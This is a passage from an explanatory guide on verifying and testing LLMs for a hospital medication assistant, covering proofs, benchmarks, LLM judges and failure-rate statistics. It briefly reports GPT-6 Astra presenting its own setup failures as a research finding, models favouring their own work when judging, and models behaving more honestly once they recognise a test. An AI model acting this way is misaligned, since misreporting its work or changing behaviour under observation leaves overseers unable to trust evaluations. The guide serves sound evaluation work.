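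In safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, the proof covers only a small classifier at the end of the language system. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, then sorts the sentence into one of two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Verifiers have to prove that the class stays the same throughout the smallest box that contains the paraphrases the researchers generated. Sentence-BERT may place other paraphrases outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

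| Network | Parameters | What verifiers try to prove | Permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Ten rules about turn advice | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| VGG16 | 138 million | The image keeps its class | Small changes to one or more pixels |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The image keeps its class | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel |
| safeNLP classifier | 4,000 | The sentence keeps its class | A box around its known paraphrases |
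| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | One token keeps the most attention | Changes much smaller than a different token |

Zhang and colleagues have taken this type of proof furthest on actual LLMs. They bounded GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, from input to output, and know of no earlier result at that size. Their calculation for the deeper layers includes an error term estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor, so the result is weaker than a full proof. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases, 150 of them on GPT-2, and found none.

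For GPT-2 medium, which is almost three times as large, they tried to certify that the token receiving the most attention in an early layer stayed the same. They succeeded in 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. A search found no counterexample in 91% of cases, so the true figure could be much higher. However, knowing which token an early layer attends to is of little use to a hospital.

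Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They analysed one layer at a time, starting each analysis from examples of that layer's possible inputs instead of tracking the whole set of possible inputs through the model from the first layer.

Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states that established methods can analyse. Their conversion covers only one layer and needs a table with a row and a column for every token sequence up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 10²⁰ entries.

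### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for models too large to analyse internally. It runs the model many times on randomly altered copies of the input and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input can then shift only a limited share of the answers.

One version for text hides most of the words at random. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a 50-word note describes a surgical patient, and each run shows the model just five of the words. If someone replaces one word in the note, the change affects only the runs in which that word is visible, or 10% of them. More generally, if k of n words are visible and r words change, the largest possible shift is

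1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For two changed words, the shift is at most 19.2%. The majority therefore survives any change of one word if more than 60% of all possible runs say "surgical", and any change of two if more than 69.2% do.

Nobody can try all the possible runs, so the hospital would estimate the share from a sample. If 700 of 1,000 runs return "surgical", the hospital can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 67%. That share is high enough to certify the answer against one changed word but not two.

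The certificate applies to the vote, not to the model, and the vote could be wrong for every version of the note. It covers replaced words but not added or reordered ones. The method would also require two million runs a day for 2,000 notes. It is least suitable when the answer depends on one word. If a single word reveals a penicillin allergy, 90% of the runs leave that word out, so the vote will probably miss the allergy. Other versions of the method add random noise to the embeddings, which brings back the problem that distance between embeddings does not measure difference in meaning.

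### Bounding the answers to one prompt

An LLM that picks tokens at random can give both good and bad answers to the same prompt on different runs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that the answer to a given prompt is acceptable. The program explores possible answers token by token, starting with the most likely, and adds up the probability of those that pass or fail.

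Suppose the right answer to a prompt is "5 mg". The model begins with "5" with probability 0.90, "50" with probability 0.06 and something else with probability 0.04. After "5", it continues with "mg" with probability 0.95, "mL" with probability 0.01 and something else with probability 0.04. Assume the answer ends there. The probability of "5 mg" is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The wrong answers found so far, "5 mL" and everything that begins with "50", have a total probability of 0.069. The probability of a right answer is therefore between 0.855 and 0.931, and checking more possible answers narrows this range. Unlike an estimate from random samples, these limits are certain.

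Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all far larger than GPT-2. They posed 300 prompts for each of three tasks, adding instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt safe if at least 90% of the probability went to acceptable answers, and risky otherwise. In a test for insecure code on the largest model, Llama 3.3, they proved 155 prompts risky and 25 safe, and left 120 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

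The method is well suited to exposing bad models. Wadhwa and colleagues compare it with an earlier method that can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. But 90% is a very low standard for critical systems. For toxic language from the 4-billion-parameter model, the average limits were 68% and 91%, which leaves 23 percentage points undecided. That is more than 2,000 times the one harmful draft in 10,000 that the medication assistant's budget allows.

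The answers in these tests had at most 32 tokens, and longer answers require more computation. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a closed model's provider may not share, and a proof for one patient's note doesn't cover the next. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results by drawing prompts at random and calculating a confidence interval, which is a statistical estimate rather than a proof. Reliability engineers have sampling methods for rare events, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting them to LLMs as an open challenge.

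### Proving the output right

A hospital may only need to prove that the output it received is right, rather than prove something about everything the model could write. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and the checker doesn't depend on how the LLM works or who owns it.

This approach suits code particularly well. Suppose an LLM writes the function that converts a prescribed dose into a pump rate. For a dose of 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a 70 kg patient and a solution of 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, the rate is 5 × 70 × 60 / 1,600, or about 13 mL per hour. Engineers can require the pump to deliver the prescribed amount to within 1%, and a program verifier such as Dafny can try to prove that it does so for every permitted dose, weight and concentration. If the LLM left out the factor of 60, the proof fails. If the proof succeeds, the hospital can run the function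 as conventional software, without the LLM.

Plans are harder to verify because their safety depends on what their steps do in the world. Suppose an LLM plans a patient's switch from antibiotic infusions to tablets. A checker can confirm that the plan schedules the first tablet within eight hours of the last infusion. It can't detect that the ward has run out of tablets unless its description of the ward includes the stock. Dantas and colleagues found no approach for LLM agents that is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while keeping the agent useful.

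For larger systems, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes attaching certificates to individual steps. It defines 22 types in the proof checker Lean, covering matters such as conflicting sources and an agent's actions. Each certificate has conditions, which in trials of one type held for almost all long passages but for fewer of the short queries written to cause trouble.

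An LLM's own explanation is no substitute for a checked proof. Wadhwa and colleagues studied two models that write out their reasoning before answering. In 22% of the cases where the code drafted in one model's reasoning passed the security test, the final answer still had a more than 10% chance of failing it. For the other model, the figure was 49%.

A program can prove that the dose in a medication order is within the limits for the recorded weight, and a guard can run such a check on every draft. But a proof shows only that the order meets the specification, and nobody has a formal definition of the right treatment. A proof that every drug on the draft is permitted would not reveal a missing anticoagulant.

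### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal published in 2024, would extend this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the world. Its proponents want to provide "high-assurance quantitative guarantees" using three components. A world model describes how actions affect the surroundings, a formal safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs an associated programme, Safeguarded AI.

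A steady drug infusion is a simple example of how this might work. In the long run, the concentration in the blood equals the infusion rate divided by the clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. Suppose the specification sets a maximum of 10 mg per litre, and the world model assumes a clearance of at least 3 litres per hour. The verifier can then prove that any rate up to 30 mg per hour is safe, whichever LLM suggested it. But in a patient with failing kidneys and a clearance of 1.5 litres per hour, 30 mg per hour leads to 20 mg per litre. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this patient, whose clearance is below the minimum that the world model assumes.

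Bloomfield and Rushby consider the proposal an exception among AI safety frameworks, most of which rely on weaker methods such as having testers attack the model. But they object that it covers only three of the eight steps of traditional safety engineering: describing the environment (step 1), setting safety requirements (step 4) and verification (step 7). It has no explicit step for hazard analysis, requirements validation or the safety case, which they consider the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps. In the infusion example, someone should ask about kidney failure during hazard analysis.

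Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the missing steps may be implicit. The proposal's supporters have an obvious reply along these lines, since nobody can write a safety specification without thinking about hazards. Hazard analysts can also inspect and correct a written world model, which they cannot do with an LLM's weights. This is a real advantage, but only if someone does the inspection. Bloomfield and Rushby list the steps separately because accidents in aviation have come from engineers overlooking a hazard rather than from faulty verification.

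The proposal is most promising where engineers already have good equations, as they do for many infusions, and can add proofs to the other steps. The medication assistant would need a world model that also covers what doctors leave out of their notes and how pharmacists respond to a draft, and nobody has equations for either.

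## Checking that a test measures the real task

Because nobody can prove that the medication assistant's drafts will be right, the hospital has to rely mainly on tests. Many of the results it sees will come from other people's tests. A provider might report, for example, that its model scores 96% on a medical benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. To judge whether such a result is evidence about drug orders, the hospital can take five steps:

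1. Write down the claim that the test should support, such as "at most one draft in 10,000 would harm the patient if the pharmacist approved it".
2. Compare the questions with a sample of the real work, including who supplies the information and who acts on the answer.
3. Find out where the questions came from, and whether the model could have seen them in training.
4. Find out who or what marked the answers, and have experts mark a sample again.
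5. Repeat the questions, both unchanged and reworded, and see whether the results hold.

### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

Engineers test for two purposes. In debug testing, they look for failures so they can fix the causes, favouring hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in service and check whether the results support a claim about how often it will fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) compares debug testing to driving lessons, where an instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to a driving test, where an examiner follows a set protocol to reach a decision.

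Suppose the hospital's pharmacists write 200 notes designed to confuse the assistant, and it gets 30 of them wrong. The failures are useful for hazard analysis, but they don't mean the assistant will fail on 15% of real notes. Fixing them may also do little for patients. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

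Most benchmarks are closer to debug testing, because their designers choose difficult questions to expose weaknesses. Zhao accepts that a benchmark can still support a reliability claim, but only with an explicit oracle, a justified link between the questions and the operational profile, and a statistical analysis of the uncertainty.

### Comparing the questions with the work

Even a benchmark that specialists write for their own field may not meet these conditions. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) describes 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations, aviation regulations and general aviation knowledge. Practitioners wrote the questions from official documents. The best of 44 models, GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly. Only a few aviation professionals took a quiz at a conference, and they scored around 95%. Brooker and Hughes intend the benchmark for business uses that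 are not safety-critical.

Half of the questions are about ground operations, and only four present a complex scenario. Nobody's actual work has exactly this mix, and the mix greatly affects the failure rate. The 31 models in the detailed analysis failed an average of 53% of the questions about US regulations but only 23% of those about ground operations. If 90% of an airline's questions were about US regulations and the rest about ground operations, these averages would imply a failure rate of 50%, compared with 26% for the opposite mix. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because mistakes in the answer key caused some of the apparent failures on US regulations.

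The multiple-choice format is another limitation. The right answer is always among the options, so the test can't show whether a model would have come up with it unaided. Such a test therefore can't check the medication assistant for one of the main hazards, omitting a needed drug.

#### Why coverage and held-out tests don't settle the matter

Engineers who test task-specific networks often measure coverage. In ordinary software, coverage is the number of code branches that the tests have run. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is the number of neurons (units that each compute one number) that the tests have activated. If a neuron in the runway detector stays inactive throughout the tests, it may respond to something that the test images lack, such as snow.

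Measuring how many neurons a test set activates is much less useful for an LLM. A set of unrelated web pages could activate most of the neurons without containing any drug orders. A test could also activate every neuron that responds to "penicillin", "allergy" and "no" without checking whether the model identifies what "no" refers to.

Engineers can instead count the categories of input that a test covers, but Zhao points out that covering many tasks doesn't show that the test matches actual use. Suppose the hospital tests 100 combinations of ward and drug class equally often, and the assistant always fails on one of them and never on the others. The error rate in the test is 1%. If that combination accounts for 20% of the hospital's orders, the error rate in service is 20%.

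The other usual tool is a held-out test set, which the team sets aside before training. This works for the runway detector because the team collects all of its images under the intended conditions before dividing them, so the test images resemble the training images and, if the team has chosen well, the view from the cockpit. An LLM's provider can also hold back part of its web text, but testing on that text measures how well the model predicts web text, which isn't what the hospital needs to know.

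Last year's hospital notes make a better test set, but a patient may have several acceptable orders, and a held-out set normally has only one right label for each input. Doctors may also write their notes differently once they know that an LLM will read them.

### Medical exams and results with real users

Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether benchmark scores predict results in practice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 adults in the UK worked through medical scenarios as if they were the patient. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly the web.

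| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The LLMs alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| An LLM that played the patient and consulted another LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People who consulted an LLM | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using an LLM chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at naming conditions, partly because they gave the LLMs incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The LLMs still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but only about a third of the conditions they suggested were right, and users were poor at identifying those.

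Exam scores didn't predict how well people did when they used the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all on conditions relevant to the study's scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Tests with simulated patients predicted real users' results hardly any better. The models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on exams, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether real users would also get better results.

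The medication assistant reads notes written by doctors, so the hospital shouldn't expect a gap of the same size. It should still test the assistant with real pharmacists, because a correct draft doesn't help if the pharmacist introduces an error.

Realistic questions can also expose problems that exams miss. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers that four chatbots gave to 222 patient-style requests for advice. They rated 5% of Claude's answers as unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama 3.

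Studies with clinicians have had mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes two randomised trials of GPT-4 on written cases. In the first, the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians was not significantly better with the model (a median score of 76%, against 74% without it). In the second, 92 physicians deciding how to treat patients scored 6.5 points higher with the model (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but spent about two minutes longer on each case. The benefit may depend on the task, even with the same model and trained users.

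Clinical decisions that experts rate more highly may not lead to better health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) in Kenya to work with or without an LLM that checked their notes during consultations. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations and rated the LLM group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The odds of an appropriate plan were 71% higher in that group.

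Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the LLM may have had a small benefit that the trial couldn't detect. Clinical officers also often disregarded the LLM's advice. In 1,000 of the most serious alerts, reviewers considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in fewer than 20% of these cases.

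### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task. A model's score was the share of the requirements for human work that its output met.

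Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that such a score still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

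In November, Epoch tested the newer versions. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On Epoch's own work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Chance could account for part of such a difference between models in a test as small as the October round, but a hospital has good reason to compare candidate models on its own notes rather than rely on the index alone.

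### Questions the model has seen before

If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, a model may have learned them in training. This is called contamination, and it can raise a score without making the model better at the task. Suppose 30% of the questions have leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 80% of the rest. Its score will be 86%.

A test isn't contaminated merely because the model was trained on the source material. Brooker and Hughes suggest that models did better on international aviation rules partly because so much of that material is freely available. An airline would want a model to have learned the rules, so the score is misleading only if the model has memorised the questions or can't apply the rules to new cases.

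The best protection against test questions appearing in training data is to write new ones and keep them private. Bean and colleagues wrote ten new scenarios, which couldn't have been in the training data of the models they tested, but they have since published the scenarios, so newer models may have been trained on them. Brooker and Hughes are holding back a second, harder set of questions. When a test has to be public, a newer equivalent can serve as a check. Epoch tested models on the computer game Slay the Spire, but it is almost ten years old and models already have a lot of information about it, so Epoch also had them play the 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting of the original and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Mantell and Stewart conclude that the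 scores on the original didn't come only from prior knowledge.

A hospital can check whether a model has memorised a published case by changing details of the case. If the patient weighs 70 kg, the hospital can change the weight to 46 kg and see whether the model's dose changes as it should. A model that has memorised the case may still give the old dose.

The hospital can also spoil its own test. If it tries 50 versions of its instructions on the same 500 notes and keeps the best-scoring version, that score will probably be too high, even if the provider never received any of the notes. The hospital needs a second set of notes that it uses only once, after choosing the instructions.

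### Who marks the answers

A test result depends on the oracle, the method used to judge the answers, as well as on the model. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on aircraft maintenance, used several oracles. A program marked the multiple-choice questions, an LLM gave answers to open questions zero, one or two points, and people marked the fault-finding problems, in which more than one line of reasoning can be valid. Another program scored translations of technical sentences from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with a reference translation. It accepted any score above 0.05, so a translation that left the "not" out of a warning would probably have passed.

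Answer keys can be wrong too. Brooker and Hughes noticed that nearly all the models disagreed with the key on certain questions, so they checked the regulations and found two errors in their key. With two wrong answers in a key of 300, even a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only 99.3%.

Expert judgment is better suited to open answers. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), panels of physicians rated answers from LLMs and from Kenyan clinicians without knowing which was which. They rated 11 aspects of the answers, including accuracy and safety, on a five-point scale. Expert grading takes a lot of time, so testers often use an LLM as the judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and usually some marking instructions, and returns a grade.

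#### Measuring agreement with experts

To check an LLM judge, experts mark a sample of the same answers without seeing its grades. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but this can be misleading when nearly all the answers are acceptable. Two markers who accept almost everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

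A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose experts reject 50 of 1,000 draft orders. The judge also rejects 50, but only 25 are the same ones, so it misses half of the bad drafts. The judge and the experts still agree on 950 drafts, or 95%. By chance they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47.

Experts also disagree with each other, so the hospital should compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between two pharmacists. In the 2023 paper that introduced the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. But choosing the better of two answers is a different task from spotting a rare dangerous dose. In Rosa and colleagues' study of translated requirements, the LLM judge agreed with a person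 only about half the time.

LLM judges also have known biases. Zheng and colleagues found that they tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. Testers can detect the order bias by swapping the answers. Models may also favour their own work. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. For the medication assistant, the greatest danger is that the judge makes the same mistake as the model. If both misread the same sentence about an allergy, the judge will approve the draft.

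#### How marking errors distort a low failure rate

Even an accurate judge can make a low failure rate impossible to measure. Let r be the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the judge misses, and a the share of correct drafts that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate is

r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × a.

Suppose the assistant fails once in 10,000 drafts, and the judge catches every failure but marks 1% of correct drafts as wrong. The measured failure rate is then 0.01% + 0.9999%, or about 1.01%, and only about one in every 101 rejected drafts is wrong. The assistant meets its risk budget but appears to fail about 100 times too often.

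The hospital can't subtract the judge's error rate unless it knows that rate extremely precisely. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of correct drafts but the hospital believed the figure was 0.98%, it would estimate a failure rate of 0.03%, three times the true value. If it believed the figure was 1.02%, its estimate would be negative.

It is more practical for pharmacists to mark the 101 rejected drafts again. That removes the false alarms but does not find the failures the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all failures, the corrected failure rate will be half the true rate. Checking a sample of the accepted drafts is unlikely to help, because fewer than one in 10,000 of them is wrong. The hospital can instead test the judge with planted errors, as it does with the pharmacists, and measure separately how many overdoses, omissions and missed allergies the judge catches.

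Whether a marking error matters depends on the claim. In Bean and colleagues' study, a program decided whether the conditions that people named matched the doctors' list. When checked against 200 cases marked by hand, the program had wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected two. This 2% error rate hardly matters when the results differ by 60 percentage points, but it would hide a failure rate of one in 10,000.

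### Repeating and rewording the questions

A single try at each question doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again. Testers use two opposite measures for repeated tries. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k tries is right, while pass^k requires all k to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, then for four tries

pass@4 = 1 − 0.03⁴ ≈ 99.9999%, but pass^4 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 89%.

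Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can run four versions of the code and keep the one that works. The pharmacist sees only one draft and has no comparable way to test it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on repeated and reworded questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in each family. The best of them scored 92.4% on this measure.

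Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The benchmark therefore deliberately concentrates on weak spots, and its figures are not failure rates in use. Part of the drop is also arithmetic, as the example of 0.97⁴ shows. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the scores less relevant to the medication assistant because it mostly reads text, though similar errors could occur with scanned letters. For these reasons, the method is more useful to a hospital than the scores.

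Consistency varies between models on medical questions too. In *Large language models in radiology exams*, Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026) asked four models the same 100 questions twice, a week apart. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's two sets of answers agreed closely (kappa 0.872), while ChatGPT-5 and Grok-4 were moderately consistent.

Small differences in wording can change an LLM's advice. Two people in Bean and colleagues' study sent an LLM very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

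The hospital could run each test note five times as written and five times with the sections reordered or the abbreviations spelled out. It should count these runs as evidence about one note, not as ten cases, because the assistant will often repeat an error it has made on a note. The hospital still needs to mark the answers when they are consistent, because the assistant can give the same wrong answer every time.

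### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently during the test than in service. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen programmed this deliberately, but an LLM may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised they were in a test. These results make it unsafe to assume that good behaviour in an obvious test will continue in service. However, both are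 about older models, the second is about honesty, and neither shows whether a model would choose doses more carefully in a test.

The hospital can make its tests harder for the model to distinguish from real use by giving the assistant the same input it will get in service. For several weeks before the launch, the hospital could send every new note to the assistant through the live system and store the drafts where no one treating the patient can see them, while the staff write orders as before. These notes would also match the hospital's current mix of patients and drugs. The trial would not show how pharmacists respond to the drafts, so the hospital has to test that separately.

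## Estimating how often the model will fail

Suppose the medication assistant has run in the background for a day, and the pharmacists who checked its 2,000 drafts found no harmful ones. The hospital's risk budget allows one harmful draft in 10,000. An assistant that produced harmful drafts ten times as often, once in 1,000, would still have a 14% chance of producing none in 2,000. The hospital therefore needs many more tests, and it can calculate how many.

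### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the assistant's probability of failure on demand. If the tests are independent random draws from the operational profile, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the hospital needs enough tests to make this chance at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

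The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 drafts without a failure, or 15 days of the assistant's output. If one draft is harmful, the required total rises to about 47,000, and if two are, it rises to about 63,000.

The hospital has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans to test 30,000 drafts, finds one failure and extends the test to 47,000. An assistant with a failure rate exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

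A good assistant can also fail the test. One that fails on average once in 30,000 drafts has a third of the permitted failure rate, but only a 37% chance of producing 30,000 drafts without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

Marking the drafts is the most laborious part of the test. At 2.33 minutes per prescription, the average for unaided junior pharmacists in the Chinese outpatient experiment, marking 30,000 drafts would take about 1,165 hours. If the pharmacists who use the assistant catch only 25% of its harmful drafts, the budget allows one harmful draft in 75,000, and the test needs 225,000 drafts, or almost four months of the assistant's output.

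### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives the number of failure-free hours needed as 3 divided by the failure rate per hour. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both published in 1993, established this limit on testing for software. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, and the assessors know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. After 30,000 drafts without a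 failure, the hospital would have about an even chance of another 30,000 without one.

Aviation avoids this problem by relying on other evidence. Pai explains that the standards for airborne software deliberately omit failure probabilities and instead require more rigorous development where a failure would be more serious. Pai expects authorities to require numerical targets for trained components as well. The hospital knows little about how the provider developed its LLM, so it has to depend more on testing. Testing against a limit of one in 10,000 is feasible, though expensive.

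### Which tests count towards the estimate

The 200 confusing notes that pharmacists wrote to find faults don't count towards the 30,000, because they don't come from the operational profile. Counting the faults they reveal doesn't help estimate the failure rate either, because many faults almost never cause a failure, like those in Adams's study of IBM software that would each cause one about every 5,000 years of use.

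If the hospital changes the model's instructions to fix a fault, it has a new system, and the earlier test results no longer automatically apply.

In an acceptance test, the decision depends on the upper confidence limit, not the best estimate. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a customer-support LLM is acceptable only if fewer than 2.5% of its conversations contain a serious failure. The estimated rate from testing is 1.8%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. The service may still be good enough, and more tests might show that it is.

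### Why an LLM is harder to measure than a classifier

The same formulas apply to any system that answers requests, but their assumptions are harder to meet for an LLM. Zhao compares several kinds of system, including image classifiers and LLM services. The last column applies the comparison to the medication assistant.

| | Image classifier | LLM service | Medication assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
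| Test unit | One prediction | One task, perhaps with several turns | One draft order |
| Oracle | A reference label, which may be wrong | Rules, people or another model, which may disagree or share a bias | A panel of pharmacists |
| Dependence | Duplicate images, or images from one source | Shared users, conversations, memory or retrieved documents | Several notes about one patient |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of image occurs | A changing mix of users, purposes, languages and histories | Notes by ward, drug and writing style |
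| Version | Network, image processing and labels | Model, instructions, settings, retrieval, filters and routing | All of these, plus the drug list |

The failure rate depends on what counts as one test. If a customer needs ten messages to settle a billing dispute, the whole conversation is one test, and counting each message separately would make the evidence look ten times larger. Assessors also have to decide in advance whether a conversation the customer abandons counts as a failure.

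The operational profile has to include the different ways people write the same thing. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old, and the experiment doesn't show how often users write in the formats that lower accuracy. But a hospital that rewrites its test notes in a standard format could still miss failures that occur with real notes.

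### Tests that are not independent

Collecting 30,000 different notes is hard, so the hospital might run each of 1,500 notes 20 times. The 20 results for one note tend to agree. If m is the number of tests per note and ρ is the correlation between two results for the same note, N tests are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 tests are worth 30,000 / 2.9, or about 10,300. If none of them fails, the hospital can claim a failure rate below about one in 3,400 instead of one in 10,000. The formula is exact for the uncertainty of an average and only a rough guide for a test without failures.

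Running each note more times hardly helps. At this correlation, any number of runs on one note gives no more information than ten independent tests, so 1,500 notes can never provide the equivalent of more than 15,000. The hospital would do better to run 30,000 notes once each, ideally from as many patients as possible, since notes about one patient on successive days also resemble each other. The correlation is also hard to measure when harmful drafts are so rare. The hospital could estimate it from minor errors, but harmful errors may cluster more than minor ones.

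Pai's system for detecting No Entry signs shows how much independence can matter. The system checks 12 successive images and alerts the pilot if the network finds the sign in at least six. Pai allows the network to miss the sign in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the sign in seven or more images about once in 20,000 approaches, which is within the target of one in 5,000. But successive images look almost the same. If the network always missed either all 12 or none, the system would fail on one approach in ten. Pai uses the assumption of independence only to set the requirement, and says engineers must verify the system with realistic, dependent images.

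### Importance sampling

Testers can save runs by concentrating on cases where failures are likely and then correcting for this choice. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of notes include a scanned letter. The assistant writes a harmful draft for nine in 1,000 of these notes and one in 100,000 of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.009 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about one in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 notes will probably contain at most two failures, too few to estimate the rate well.

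The hospital instead takes half of its 10,000 test notes from those with scanned letters. It can expect 45 failures among these 5,000 notes. Notes with scanned letters are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The weighted total is 0.9 failures in 10,000 notes, which is close to the true rate and much less subject to chance.

In general, if P(x) is the probability of input x in use and Q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from N tests is

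(1/N) × Σ fail(x) × P(x) / Q(x),

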